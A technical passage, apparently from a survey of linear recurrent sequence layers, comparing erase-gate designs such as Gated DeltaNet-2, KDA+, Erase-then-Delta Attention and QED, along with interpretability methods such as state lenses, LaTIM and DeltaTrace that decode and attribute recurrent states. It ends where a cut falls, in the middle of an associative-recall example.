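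Hatamizadeh and colleagues tested variants of the layer in models with 1.3 billion parameters. Two variants replace one gate with its average over all channels, and another removes the erase. The table includes their KDA model for comparison. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text, so lower is better. The other two columns give the percentage of correct answers on tests from RULER, a set of long-text retrieval tasks.

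| Variant | Perplexity on WikiText | One hard-to-compress item, 2K tokens | Several competing keys, 4K tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| KDA | 16.81 | 63.2 | 28.0 |
| Only the write gate varies by channel | 16.55 | 71.4 | 30.6 |
| Only the erase gate varies by channel | 16.12 | 84.6 | 35.2 |
| Both gates vary by channel | 15.90 | 89.8 | 37.8 |
| Both gates, no erase | 16.28 | 72.1 | 30.9 |

The erase gate accounts for most of the improvement over KDA. With competing keys, the full layer beats KDA by 9.8 points, the variant with only a channel-wise erase gate by 7.2, and the variant with only a channel-wise write gate by 2.6.

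The last row comes from a separately trained model that only adds to its decayed state. This model has no erase step, so Hatamizadeh and colleagues applied its erase gate to the query instead, which kept the number of parameters the same. The model scores 17.7 and 6.9 points below the full layer on the two retrieval tests. The researchers conclude that the extra gates alone cannot explain the retrieval gains and that erasing also contributes.

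However, the model without an erase does better than KDA, which has one, on all three measures in the table, though KDA scores higher on another retrieval test, by 89.0 per cent to 85.4. Training can evidently make up for a missing erase if the layer has other ways to control what it stores and reads, so the value of an erase depends on the rest of the design.

Separate gates also performed better in larger hybrid models with 31.6 billion parameters, of which 3.2 billion are active for each token. Gated DeltaNet-2 averaged 62.67 per cent on tests of knowledge, code, mathematics and common sense, compared with 61.25 for KDA and 60.14 for Mamba-2. These models included a few attention layers with access to the whole text, so a better recurrent layer still helped when the model could also use attention to retrieve earlier tokens.

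### When an erase makes the state grow

With separate gates, an erase can make the state larger. *KDA+* (Zhang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) traced this side effect to the direction of the erase vector. In Gated DeltaNet and KDA, the layer reads and subtracts along the same key, so an erase can never make the state larger. In Gated DeltaNet-2, the gated erase vector usually points in a slightly different direction from the key.

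Suppose the key is again (0.6, 0.8), the erase vector is (0.6, 0), and one column of the state is (−0.6, 0.8), which has length one. Reading this column with the whole key would give 0.28, and an ordinary full erase would subtract 0.28 times the key. Reading it with the gated erase vector gives −0.36 instead, so the layer adds 0.36 times the key to the column. The result is (−0.384, 1.088), which has a length of about 1.15, so an operation meant to remove content has made the column about 15 per cent longer.

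Zhang and colleagues calculate the largest growth that a single erase can cause. Let μ be the inner product of the erase vector and the key, and γ the length of the part of the erase vector at right angles to the key. The erase multiplies the length of a column by at most

½[√(μ² + γ²) + √((2 − μ)² + γ²)]

This equals one if γ is zero and exceeds one otherwise. In the example, μ is 0.36 and γ is 0.48, which gives 1.154. To guarantee that the state did not grow at that token, the decay factor would have to be below about 0.87.

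Growth at one token need not continue at the next, because the enlarged content may no longer point in a direction that the next erase enlarges. But Zhang and colleagues show that it can continue, by constructing two tokens whose erases, applied in turn, each leave the content pointing in a direction that the other enlarges. Even with a decay of 0.99 at every token and no new writes, the state grows by about 7.8 per cent with each pair, so after 100 tokens it would be about 42 times its original size.

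They also found the problem in practice when they trained models of about 1.6 billion parameters with Gated DeltaNet-2 layers on sequences of 64K tokens, much longer than the 4K tokens Hatamizadeh and colleagues used. Across two architectures and four combinations of random seeds, 7 of the 21 training stages they started failed numerically. One of the seven had finished on a first attempt but failed when the researchers repeated it. Some of the runs that finished also came close to failing. In one, an entry of the state reached about 3 × 10³⁶, near the largest number the 32-bit format can represent.

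To find the cause, the researchers replayed the sequence that had made one run fail and examined one head. At 89.6 per cent of the tokens, erase and decay together could enlarge the state in some direction, by up to 13.5 per cent. In a second replay, they set every write after the first 64 tokens to zero and kept the recorded keys, gates and decay factors. The state of the Gated DeltaNet-2 head still grew, while the states of the corresponding heads in Gated DeltaNet and KDA models shrank. This shows that the erase, rather than the accumulation of new content, drove the growth in that head. Because the head came from a run that had already failed, the test does not show how common such heads are.

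RWKV-7 also removes content along one vector and reads it along another. *Complex KDA* (2026) compares what different update rules can compute and notes that RWKV-7 and Gated DeltaNet-2 both allow the state to grow in this way by default.

KDA+ avoids the growth by using the same vector on both sides of the erase. It multiplies each entry of the key by the square root of the matching entry in the erase gate, giving p = √m⊙k, and erases with (I − ppᵀ). In the example, p is (0.6, 0), and the column (−0.6, 0.8) shrinks to (−0.384, 0.8), with a length of 0.89. If the layer wrote only along p, it could not store anything in a channel that it does not erase. It therefore also writes along the rest of the key, k − p, and makes this extra write larger in channels that decay quickly.

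In models with only recurrent layers, KDA+ averaged 11.62 per cent on RULER tasks at 128K tokens, compared with 9.96 for KDA and 4.82 for Gated DeltaNet-2. In hybrid models, KDA+ scored only slightly higher than Gated DeltaNet-2, at 8.78 per cent compared with 8.57. All these scores are low, and the main comparison used one random seed. The stability result is more certain than the retrieval result because it follows from the update rule.

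### A separate address for erasing

All the layers above except RWKV-7 build their erase vector from the key they write to. If a new fact makes an old one obsolete but has a different key, the layer can only wait for the old one to decay or for a later token to use its key. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Erase-then-Delta Attention*, propose a layer that can erase in one place and write in another at the same token. Most of them work on the Qwen team. Their update is

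Sₜ = (I − b k kᵀ)(I − g u uᵀ)Diag(w)Sₜ₋₁ + b k vᵀ

The vector u is the extra erase address. The layer computes it from the token with a learned projection and scales it to length one. The number g, between 0 and 1, sets the strength of this erase. The operations run from right to left, so the state first decays, then the layer erases at u, and then it erases and writes at k as usual.

Suppose the state again has the rows (4, 0) and (0, 3) and does not decay. A token writes the value (0, 2) at the key (1, 0) with b = 1, and erases at the address (0, 1) with g = 1. The extra erase empties the second row. The usual update then replaces (4, 0) in the first row with (0, 2). A Gated DeltaNet layer with the same key would leave the second row unchanged. Erasing first matters when u and k overlap, because an erase at u after the write would also remove part of the new value.

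Li and colleagues trained hybrid models in which one in four layers used attention. With 25 billion parameters, the new design averaged 49.38 per cent on six tests of knowledge, reasoning and coding, compared with 48.31 for KDA and 48.16 for Gated DeltaNet. With 2.5 billion parameters, it scored 28.44, compared with 27.81 for KDA. After further training on longer texts, it scored higher than the other designs on RULER from 4K to 16K tokens and close to them from 32K to 128K.

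They then examined when the trained model used its extra erase. For each head and token, they averaged the decay factors over all channels to get ᾱ, then calculated a strength for each way of removing content: 1 − ᾱ for decay, ᾱb for the erase at the write key, and ᾱg for the extra erase at u. For example, if ᾱ = 0.95, b = 0.2 and g = 0.6, the strengths are 0.05, 0.19 and 0.57, and the extra erase makes up about 70 per cent of the total.

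Across all heads and tokens, decay accounted for 35.4 per cent of the total, the erase at the write key for 31.8 per cent and the extra erase for 32.8 per cent. The extra erase's share rose to 69.1 per cent where ᾱ was at least 0.9. Li and colleagues conclude that the model uses the extra erase mainly where little would otherwise fade.

Part of this rise follows from the definition, because when decay is weak, the other two shares grow even if b and g stay the same. The definition cannot explain why the extra erase was about three times as strong as the erase at the write key in these cases, although the two were nearly equal overall. The shares also reflect gate settings rather than the amount of content removed. An erase with g = 0.6 removes nothing if the state holds nothing at that address, and an erase in one direction affects far less of the state than an equally strong decay of all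 128 channels. Li and colleagues make the same point and do not treat the shares as amounts of information removed.

In a second test, the researchers examined the direction of the extra erase. They replayed the sequence of states with the same gates but different erase addresses, and measured how much the erase changed the current token's reading, as a fraction of that reading.

| Erase address | Average relative change in the reading |
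|---|---|
| Learned by the model | 0.064 |
| Taken from another head | 0.115 |
| Random | 0.143 |
| Same as the write key | 0.223 |

Erasing at the learned address disturbed the reading least, so the direction learned in training was not arbitrary. The model may be removing obsolete content while protecting what the current token needs. Alternatively, the learned addresses may point to parts of the state that hold little to remove. The test cannot distinguish between these explanations because it does not measure how much content is removed or whether that content was needed later.

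The learned addresses were also nearly at right angles to the write keys, so the model was not simply repeating the erase at the write key. The average size of their inner product was 0.105, compared with about 0.07 for random directions in 128 dimensions and 1 for identical directions.

In a third test, Li and colleagues tried to read old values back using the keys they were stored under, and KDA did better than the new design. An extra erase removes some content that should be kept under a strict test of memory. They add that their measurements do not link any single erase to a better prediction.

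### An erase direction taken from the query

Gupta, Das and Gupta (2026), in *The Query Knows What to Forget*, start from the reading side. A query picks up every stored value whose key overlaps with it, including values that the current token does not need. The erase depends on the key, so it may miss this interference. Their design, the Query-derived Erase Direction (QED), adds a second part to the erase vector of Gated DeltaNet-2:

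e = m⊙k + λd

The layer computes d by multiplying the query by the erase gate and removing the component along the key. Each head learns its own strength λ, between 0 and 0.25.

Despite its name, the added direction leaves the interfering value in the state. Suppose the state has the rows (4, 0) and (0, 3) and does not decay. A token has the key (1, 0), the value (0, 2) and the query (0.6, 0.8), and all its gates are fully open. Gated DeltaNet-2 changes the first row to (0, 2), and reading with the query gives (0, 3.6). Of this, 1.2 comes from the new value and 2.4 from the old value in the second row. In QED, d is (0, 0.8), and reading the state with d gives (0, 2.4). If λ = 0.25, QED subtracts a quarter of this from the new first row, which becomes (0, 1.4), and leaves the second row unchanged. Reading with the query now gives (0, 3.24).

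The interference has fallen by 0.36, but the second row still holds (0, 3). The layer has stored a small negative copy of the interfering value under the new key, and a later query of (1, 0) will read 1.4 instead of 2. The correction changes the current reading only if the query overlaps with the key, because all changes to the state lie along the key.

The design also affects stability. Gupta and colleagues point out that the added direction does not change one eigenvalue of the erase, the factor by which it scales content stored exactly under the current key. But according to the formula in KDA+, stored content can grow even with that eigenvalue unchanged, because growth also depends on the part of the erase vector at right angles to the key, and QED changes that part. In this example, μ is 1 and γ is 0.2, so a single erase could enlarge a column by about 2 per cent.

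The researchers trained models of 340 million parameters on texts of 2,048 tokens and tested whether they could find one item in longer texts. They used two random seeds and included a control whose added direction was random and fixed for each head. At 16K tokens, the scores were as follows:

| Model | First seed | Second seed |
|---|---|---|
| Gated DeltaNet-2 | 21.8 | 21.2 |
| Random added direction | 22.0 | 47.0 |
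| QED | 39.8 | 59.8 |

QED did better than both alternatives with each seed at every length beyond the training length. But with the second seed, a random direction produced about two-thirds of the gain at 16K tokens. Scores also varied widely between runs of the same design. Gated DeltaNet-2 scored 93.4 per cent at 4K tokens with one seed and 79.2 with the other. At 8K tokens, a version of QED with neither the gate nor the removal of the key component scored 91.0 with one seed and 17.2 with the other. Differences of a few points between single training runs, including several reported for the other designs, could therefore easily be due to chance.

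Gupta and colleagues also changed λ at every token of the prompt and the answer in the trained models, keeping all the weights fixed. In the model from the second seed, accuracy at 16K tokens was 73.0 per cent at double the trained strength, 65.6 at the trained strength, 55.0 without the added direction and 44.8 with its sign reversed, so this model evidently used the added direction. In the model from the first seed, accuracy was 41.8 per cent at the trained strength and 41.4 without the added direction.

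Training with the added direction raised accuracy by 18 points with the first seed and almost 39 with the second, but switching it off in the finished models lowered accuracy by less than half a point and about 11 points, respectively. The scores at the trained strength differ somewhat between the two sets of tests, so these figures are not exactly comparable, but that difference is too small to explain the gap. Most of the benefit must come from what the rest of the model learned during training. A better score after training with a new erase is therefore weak evidence about what that erase does when the finished model runs.

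### A direct test of the erase

A direct test would switch off the erase in a trained model, keep the write and check whether the model still answers with an outdated fact. A prompt might say that a parcel is in Leeds, later say that it is now in York, and then ask where it is. At the tokens that give the new location, the researcher would replace the update of a Gated DeltaNet layer with

Sₜ = a Sₜ₋₁ + b k vᵀ

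and compare the logits for Leeds and York with those of an unedited run. Setting b to zero would not work, because it removes the write as well. The full experiment has four conditions. With the numbers from the first example of the delta rule, where the decayed state returns r = (3.6, 0), the new value is v = (0, 2) and b = 0.5, the key returns these values afterwards:

| | Write kept | Write removed |
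|---|---|---|
| Erase kept | (1.8, 1) | (1.8, 0) |
| Erase removed | (3.6, 1) | (3.6, 0) |

The first component comes from the old fact and the second from the new one. If the model relies on the erase to update facts, removing the erase should make Leeds more likely relative to York. Running the erase without the write would show whether the erase alone suppresses the old answer.

The test also needs prompts in which the second sentence moves a different parcel. Removing the erase should matter less there, and if it has the same effect, the edit is probably disturbing the model generally. Adding a matrix of the same size under a random key would also check for this.

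The test could show no effect for several reasons. The two sentences might produce keys that hardly overlap, so that the erase missed the old location. Researchers can check for this in advance by measuring how much of the old value is in r. Decay between the two sentences might also have already weakened the old fact so much that the erase made no difference. In a hybrid model, the attention layers can look up both sentences in their key-value caches, so the test is easier to interpret in a model with only recurrent layers.

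Switching off the erase at every token would be simpler, but it would change the state far more than is needed to answer the question. Old content would pile up under every key that recurs in the text, and the state could grow larger than it ever did in training. The answers might then get worse for reasons unrelated to outdated facts.

The published experiments cover parts of this test. The replay in KDA+ kept the erase and removed the writes, but it measured the size of the state, not the model's answers. Li and colleagues changed the address of the erase and measured the current reading. Gupta and colleagues came closest, because they switched off part of an erase and measured the model's answers. But they removed only the direction taken from the query and left the erase at the key in place, and their prompts asked for an item that never changed.

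## Reading: what the state contains and which tokens put it there

A recurrent layer passes stored information to the rest of the model by reading its state. To find out what the state contains at a given point in a text, researchers decode it into words. They also split individual readings into one contribution per token to see which earlier tokens each reading comes from.

### A lens for the recurrent state

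To decode a state, a researcher needs a map from its entries to vocabulary words. A map trained on labelled examples may compute things that the model never computes. The Jacobian lens avoids this problem by building the map from the model's own derivatives.

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues introduced this lens for transformers in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). They measured how the model's final residual vectors change, on average, when a residual vector in an earlier layer changes slightly. These averages form a matrix J. Multiplying J by a residual vector estimates what that vector contributes to the final ones, and the model's own last steps turn the result into a ranking of words. The logit lens leaves out J, and the tuned lens replaces it with a map trained to reproduce the model's final prediction. According to *Interpreting Language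 Model Hidden States at Scale* (Pettyjohn, Sakarvadia and colleagues, 2026), that training goal can make a tuned lens skip ahead to the prediction and miss the concepts that come before it.

Wang and Reid, in *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember*, extended the method to recurrent states. Their state lens is

Jˢ = average of ∂Z/∂s

Here s is the state written out as one long list of numbers, and Z is the sum of the final residual vectors at the current position and all later ones. The average covers 1,000 Wikipedia passages, each cut to 128 tokens, and leaves out the first 16 positions and the last. Every recurrent layer below the model's last layer has its own lens.

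The formula describes the full-path version of the lens. The readout-only version leaves out the route through later states of the same layer. Suppose a state is a single number that is multiplied by 0.9 at each token, and every token reads it at full strength. Raising the number by one adds 1 to the current output and 0.9, 0.81 and 0.73 to the next three. The readout-only derivative is 1, while the full-path derivative over these four tokens is about 3.44. The full-path version therefore gives more weight to content that lasts.

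The lenses for the residual stream and the state both produce vectors in the coordinates of the final residual stream, so a researcher can add the two vectors and decode the sum. Wang and Reid call this a joint readout. They tested adding the vectors as they are and adding them after scaling each to length one, which keeps the longer vector from dominating the sum.

### Which concepts the lens recovers

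Wang and Reid tested the lenses on prompts whose answers depend on a concept the prompt does not name. One prompt asks what lies across the northern border of the US state that contains the Space Needle. The intermediate concept is Seattle, and the answer is Canada. The prompts come from six families of 55 to 107 prompts each.

The researchers scored each intermediate concept by its best rank in any layer. A concept that ranks first in any layer scores 1, one whose best rank is tenth scores about 0.5, and one that never enters the top 100 scores 0. The table gives the average scores for the 2.7-billion-parameter Mamba-2. The last column gives the scores for a control test on a shuffled state.

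| Task family | Residual Jacobian lens | Better of logit and tuned lens | State lens | State lens on shuffled state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-step questions | 0.475 | 0.441 | 0.557 | 0.021 |
| Multilingual | 0.362 | 0.449 | 0.615 | 0.056 |
| Order of operations | 0.460 | 0.666 | 0.795 | 0.164 |
| Poetry | 0.029 | 0.049 | 0.101 | 0.049 |
| Association | 0.058 | 0.036 | 0.237 | 0.022 |
| Typo correction | 0.303 | 0.292 | 0.706 | 0.040 |

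The state lens has the highest score in all six families. Each lens is scored by its best rank across 63 layers, which gives it many chances to hit the right word by luck. The shuffled state's low scores show that luck explains little of the result, except in poetry. For order of operations, the state lens leads the residual Jacobian lens by 0.335 but the tuned lens by only 0.129. For typo correction, every residual lens scores far lower than the state lens.

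Adding the residual stream to the state raised the score for multi-step questions to 0.679, and the scaled sum of the two scored higher than either one alone in every family except association. But adding a shuffled state to the residual stream also beat the residual lens alone in four families. In poetry, the shuffled state raised the score from 0.029 to 0.092 and the real one raised it to 0.114, so most of the gain does not depend on what the state contains. In typo correction, the shuffled state raised the score from 0.303 to 0.350 and the real one raised it to 0.714, so nearly all of the gain comes from the state's contents.

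The other models gave similar but less uniform results. Wang and Reid tested the SISO and MIMO versions of Mamba-3, a newer member of the family.

| Model | Families in which the state lens beat the residual lens | Families in which the plain sum beat the residual lens |
|---|---|---|
| Mamba-1, 2.8 billion parameters | 5 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| Mamba-2, 2.7 billion | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| Mamba-3 SISO, 1.5 billion | 5 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
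| Mamba-3 MIMO, 1.5 billion | 4 of 6 | 5 of 6 |

The middle column uses whichever version of the state lens scored higher in each family, which slightly favours the state. In Nemotron 3.5, Nvidia's hybrid of Mamba-2 and attention layers, the plain sum beat the residual lens in four families. This is weaker evidence, because the residual lens beat the simple logit lens in only one family, and neither lens covers the key-value caches. None of these models uses the delta rule, so the results do not show how well a state lens would work on Gated DeltaNet, where later tokens can erase what earlier ones stored.

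Concepts also tend to become readable at an earlier layer in the state than in the residual stream. In Mamba-1, Mamba-2 and Mamba-3, recovery for multi-step, multilingual and arithmetic prompts peaked earlier in the state, although recovery for typo correction often peaked earlier in the residual stream. When the researchers used only the middle half of Mamba-2's layers, the state lens still performed better in all six families.

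A concept can be in the state and still get a low score. The lens applies the same map to every text, although the model reads the state with a different query at each token. If the model stores something under a key that few queries match, the average derivative for that content will be small and the lens may miss it. Wang and Reid measured how much derivatives differ between texts in Mamba-2's residual stream. They compared the derivative matrices from 200 passages in pairs, on a scale where 1 means that two matrices point the same way and 0 means that they are unrelated. The average similarity was 0.03 at the first layer and 0.54 at layer 56, so an average map describes the early layers poorly.

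### How long content stays readable

The Space Needle prompt also shows how the two lenses can differ over time. In layer 28 of Mamba-2, the state lens ranks Seattle first from the end of the word "Needle" to the end of the prompt. In the residual lens, Seattle also appears at "Needle", but it drops out of the top 100 in every layer while the model processes "its northern border" and reappears at the last token.

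A second prompt, about the month whose birthstone is the emerald, shows the opposite pattern. The model correctly answers 5, and "May" becomes readable in the residual stream near the end of the prompt, but it never enters the state lens's top 100. The model may work out the month only when the answer requires it, or the state may hold the month in a form that the lens cannot decode. Wang and Reid chose both prompts as illustrations, so they do not show which pattern is more common.

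For a broader test, the researchers gave the models ten 80-word lists of countries, first names, surnames and cities. After each word, they counted how many of the words read so far appeared in the lens's top five in at least one layer. The table gives the average over the last quarter of each list.

| Model | What the lens reads | Layers with a lens | List words found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba-1 | State | 63 | 7.5 |
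| Mamba-2 | State | 63 | 6.7 |
| Mamba-3 SISO | State | 23 | 5.9 |
| Nemotron 3.5 | State | 23 | 3.1 |
| Pythia-2.8B, a transformer | Residual stream | 31 | 2.1 |

Different layers can reveal different words, so the count can exceed five and depends heavily on how many layers the researchers examine. When they examined 63 layers of Mamba-2 instead of 23, the count rose from 3.1 to 6.7. In Mamba-1, it rose from 0.3 with a small selection of layers to 7.5 with all 63. Researchers therefore cannot use these figures to rank the models by memory. Another counting method, which breaks the decoded state into a combination of word directions, gave 18.7 words for Mamba-1 and 18.6 for Mamba-2.

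The saved results record how many words were found but not which ones. If the seven or so words found in Mamba-2 were usually the last seven on the list, the experiment would show much shorter persistence than if they came from all parts of it. It would also help to count unlisted words of the same kinds, because a lens that tends to produce country names in this context will produce some of the listed countries by chance.

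### Readable content and used content

A lens may read a concept that the model does not use. Pettyjohn and colleagues found a related mismatch in transformers. The components where a behaviour was easiest to read were not always those where an intervention changed it most.

Wang and Reid tested the state more directly with an ablation. For each layer and token, they selected up to ten lens directions that together best described Mamba-2's state, and removed the part of the state along those directions. They did this in all 33 layers of the model's middle half. All 37 of the model's originally correct answers stayed correct.

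The model may not have needed the removed content, or it may have obtained the same information from the remaining layers, the residual stream or parts of the state outside the ten directions. The ablation does not distinguish between these explanations, but it gives no evidence that the model relied on what the lens read. Edits that push the state along these directions can change which word the model produces, so the directions do have some connection to the output.

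### What the state loses

Researchers can also reconstruct the whole text from the state and see what is missing, rather than use a lens to look for particular concepts. Hossain, Logan and colleagues (2025) did this in *Characterizing Mamba's Selective Memory using Auto-Encoders* for Mamba models with 130 million to 1.4 billion parameters. They ran a text through a frozen model, copied its final recurrent states and the contents of its short convolutions into a second Mamba model, the decoder, and trained the decoder to reproduce the text. They trained a separate decoder for each text length, from 4 to 256 tokens.

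With the smallest model, the overlap between original and reconstruction was 98.6 out of 100 for texts of 4 tokens, 85.0 for 128 tokens and 66.6 for 256. To see which tokens were lost, the researchers calculated an omission rate, which is one minus the ratio of a token's count in the reconstructions to its count in the originals. If a token appears ten times in the originals and six times in the reconstructions, its omission rate is 40 per cent.

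In news texts of 256 tokens, numbers had the highest omission rate of any part of speech, at 50.8 per cent in the smallest model and 22.7 per cent in the largest. Among names, those of organisations had the highest rate, at 35.8 and 12.3 per cent. The smallest model also preserved some kinds of text better than others at this length. Overlap was 69.7 for general web text, 41.6 for mathematics problems and 0.5 for random sequences of numbers. It was 59.7 for tweets in African American Vernacular English and 65.3 for their Standard American English counterparts.

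Hossain and colleagues suggest that rarity in training may be part of the explanation. In a sample of the training data, each distinct number appeared 14 times on average. Determiners, which are words such as "the", had the lowest omission rate, and each distinct one appeared about 16,000 times on average.

Part of the difference between word types may instead reflect how predictable the words are, not how well the state preserves them. The decoder is itself a language model, so it can fill in a likely "the" without any help from the state, but it cannot guess a random number. This would also explain the paper's finding that texts that are less predictable to the model lose more tokens. The researchers acknowledge that decoder errors could affect the omission rates, but argue that the method reproduces earlier findings about text length and model size.

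The paper's evidence on position is unclear. According to the text, the start of a sequence is omitted up to six times as often as the end, which fits the gradual decay of a recurrent state. But the caption of the corresponding figure reports more errors at later positions. A decoder that writes from left to right can also build up errors towards the end, so a count of errors by position includes both information lost from the state and mistakes made by the decoder.

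When a model fails to recall something, the information may be missing from the state, or the query may have failed to retrieve it. *Beyond State Capacity* (2026) tested this in Mamba with lists in which each entry pairs a name with one of 20 professions. The researchers trained a linear classifier in each layer to identify an entry's profession from states saved at later entries, using flagged and unflagged versions of the lists. The classifiers did better on the flagged version and succeeded at much earlier layers. The model itself was also more accurate on the flagged version, so the paper attributes the failures to poor storage.

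This is consistent with a storage problem but does not rule out a reading problem. The classifier applies the same weights to every list, while the model can form a query from the name it has to look up. The classifier might therefore miss a profession that the state stores under the key for the associated name, even though the right query would retrieve it.

### Splitting a reading into earlier writes

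To find out which tokens a reading comes from, a researcher can unroll the recurrence. Let Aₜ = aₜ(I − bₜkₜkₜᵀ) stand for the decay and erase of a Gated DeltaNet head at token t, so that its update becomes Sₜ = AₜSₜ₋₁ + bₜkₜvₜᵀ. Substituting the same formula for Sₜ₋₁, then for Sₜ₋₂ and so on back to an empty state gives

Sₜ = Σⱼ Aₜ Aₜ₋₁ … Aⱼ₊₁ bⱼ kⱼ vⱼᵀ

The sum runs over all tokens j up to t, and the write of token t itself has no A in front of it. Every write is still in the sum, multiplied by all the decays and erases that came after it. Reading with the query qₜ gives

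oₜ = Σⱼ wₜⱼ vⱼ, where wₜⱼ = bⱼ qₜᵀ Aₜ Aₜ₋₁ … Aⱼ₊₁ kⱼ

The reading is a weighted sum of the tokens' values, like the output of an attention head. Each pair of tokens has a single number as its weight, so a researcher can plot the weights in a grid, as with attention weights. In Mamba-2, the weight is the match between query and key, multiplied by all the decays between the two tokens.

As an example with an erase, suppose token 1 stores v₁ under the key (1, 0) with b = 1, and token 2 has a = 0.9, b = 0.5 and the key (0.6, 0.8). The table gives both tokens' weights when token 2 reads the state.

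| Query | Weight of token 1 | Weight of token 1 without the erase | Weight of token 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0.738 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| (0, 1) | −0.216 | 0 | 0.4 |

With the query (0, 1), the first token has a negative weight, because the erase at an overlapping key left a negative copy of v₁ in that direction. Unlike ordinary attention weights, these weights can be negative and need not add up to one, so a researcher cannot treat them as shares of a whole.

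### LaTIM: token contributions in Mamba

A token's weight is a poor measure of its influence if the token's value is small or if later steps in the layer remove most of it. In *LaTIM*, Pitorro and Treviso (2025) therefore calculated what each token contributes to the full output of a Mamba-1 or Mamba-2 layer. They multiplied each token's weight by its value, applied the layer's output gate and final projection, and measured the length of the resulting vector.

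The short convolution before the recurrence and the nonlinear function that follows the convolution, SiLU, make this harder, as they did for Sen Sharma and colleagues. A researcher cannot divide SiLU's output exactly among the tokens, because applying SiLU to a sum differs from applying it to each part and adding the results. For example, SiLU turns 1 into about 0.73 and 2 into about 1.76, so two tokens that supply 1 each produce about 1.76 together, but applying SiLU to each and adding the results gives about 1.46. Pitorro and Treviso compared several approximations and found that applying SiLU to each part separately gave the smallest error.

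The LaTIM paper first tested its method on copying, where the correct source of each token is known. It trained models with 13 million parameters to repeat a string of 50 tokens, then checked whether the contributions pointed from each copied token to its original or an immediate neighbour of the original. On average precision, which is 1 if a method ranks every correct link above every other, LaTIM scored 0.86 for Mamba-2, compared with 0.49 for Mamba-Attention, an earlier method that works from the weights. For Mamba-1, LaTIM scored 0.41 and Mamba-Attention scored 0.36, although another way of measuring the contributions raised LaTIM's score to 0.47.

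The second test compared the contributions with human word alignments in German-to-English translation. In a Mamba-1 model with 130 million parameters, LaTIM's alignment error was 0.46 in its best layer and Mamba-Attention's was 0.84. But choosing the best layer requires knowing the correct alignment. When Pitorro and Treviso combined all layers into one score, LaTIM's error rose to 0.68, higher than the 0.50 of MambaLRP, a method that traces relevance backwards through the whole model.

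They also used LaTIM to examine failures. In one prompt, a Mamba-2 model with 370 million parameters had to find the number paired with one of several keys, but it gave the wrong number. The token contributions did not consistently focus on the correct key, which suggests that the error arose before or during the read. The map alone cannot show whether the model stored the number badly or matched the query badly.

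To check whether the SiLU approximation distorted the results, Pitorro and Treviso removed SiLU from a Mamba-2 model, which makes the decomposition exact, and continued training it. The alignment error was 0.46, compared with 0.47 for the original model with the approximation, and translation quality hardly changed. The approximation therefore seems to do little harm in this task, although its error grew from 0.21 in the first third of the layers to 0.57 in the last third. Pitorro and Treviso expect that the method could extend to DeltaNet with some changes. For Gated DeltaNet, it would have to use the full product of decay and erase matrices in the formula above.

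### What fixed weights leave out

The unrolled sum is exact for one run of one layer, but it treats that run's keys, queries and gates as fixed when they also depend on the text. Suppose a word such as "now" makes the next token write with b = 0.9 instead of 0.1, and the current query matches the next token's key exactly. The reading then contains 0.9 times the next token's value, so that token gets a weight of 0.9. "Now" may get a weight of zero, even though the reading would contain only 0.1 times that value without it.

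Erasing causes a similar problem. In the two-token example with the query (1, 0), token 2 lowered the weight of v₁ from 0.9 to 0.738. In the unrolled sum, this change appears only as a smaller contribution from token 1, although token 2 caused it. The delta rule gives another way to divide the same reading between the tokens. Token 2 writes a correction, half the difference between v₂ and the old value it found, which contributes 0.3v₂ − 0.162v₁ to the reading. Token 1 then keeps its weight of 0.9. Both divisions add up to the same reading, and the formula gives no reason to prefer either. Researchers can use the first to trace where the stored content came from and the second to find which tokens changed the memory.

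Another difficulty is that values in higher layers no longer represent single tokens. By layer 20, the vector at a position combines information from many earlier positions, so a large weight on that position does not show that the word there mattered.

### DeltaTrace: comparing two runs

*DeltaTrace* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lets the keys, queries and gates change. It runs the model twice on the same stored response, once with the original prompt and once with the tokens under study replaced by the end-of-sequence token, and sums the log-probabilities of the response's tokens in each run. The difference between the sums measures how much the replaced tokens together supported the response, and the method divides this difference among them.

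DeltaTrace works backwards from the response through every operation in the model and splits each change in an output among the changes in its inputs. For example, suppose that the state and the query are single numbers, which a reading multiplies together. If the state is 1 in the masked run and 3 in the original, and the query is 2 in the masked run and 4 in the original, the reading rises from 2 to 12. Holding the query at its original value would attribute 8 of this rise of 10 to the state, and holding it at its masked value would attribute 4. DeltaTrace uses the average query, 3, and the average state, 2, so it attributes 3 × 2 = 6 to the change in the state and 2 × 2 = 4 to the change in the query, which add up to 10.

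For a Gated DeltaNet layer, Liang and colleagues apply this idea to the whole sequence of updates. They calculate the split twice, starting once from the original run and once from the masked run, and average the results. The backward pass then assigns part of the change to the values, keys, queries, decay gates and write strengths, and traces each of them back to the tokens that affected it. In the "now" example, masking the word lowers the next token's write strength, so "now" gets credit for the change. Each token gets a positive score if it supported the response and a negative one if it opposed it, and the scores add up to the measured difference.

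The researchers tested the method on Qwen3.5-9B, a hybrid with Gated DeltaNet and attention layers, using 1,243 examples from 13 tasks. They compared it with FlashTrace, an earlier method that traces importance through long responses. For the first three tasks, the table shows how much of the relevant evidence each method ranked in the top 10 per cent of tokens. The last task, HotpotQA, requires combining several facts, and the table shows the share of questions for which the top 30 per cent of tokens contained all of those facts.

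| Task | FlashTrace | DeltaTrace |
|---|---|---|
| Find the values of two keys | 52.9% | 71.9% |
| Find the values of eight keys | 10.7% | 14.6% |
| Find two values of one key | 60.5% | 83.5% |
| HotpotQA | 58.3% | 95.8% |

A second test masked the highest-ranked tokens step by step and measured how quickly the response became less likely. DeltaTrace did better on 9 of the 13 tasks, but FlashTrace did better on all three that require several keys. The test's design favours DeltaTrace because it masks tokens with the same end-of-sequence token that DeltaTrace uses for its comparison. The evidence test does not have this bias because it relies on independent annotations.

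DeltaTrace's scores could change with a different replacement token, and splitting joint changes equally is a convention. The scores for Qwen3.5-9B also combine effects that passed through the recurrent states and the attention layers, so they do not test the Gated DeltaNet calculation on its own. Within each update, that calculation handles the new value v and the old value r separately, so a researcher could go beyond a score per token and estimate how much of a response's probability depended on what a layer wrote and how much on what it erased.

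## Associative recall: how writes and reads work together

Associative recall is the task of returning the value that appeared with a key earlier in the text. A typical prompt lists some pairs and then repeats one of the keys:

B 7 D 4 F 1 D

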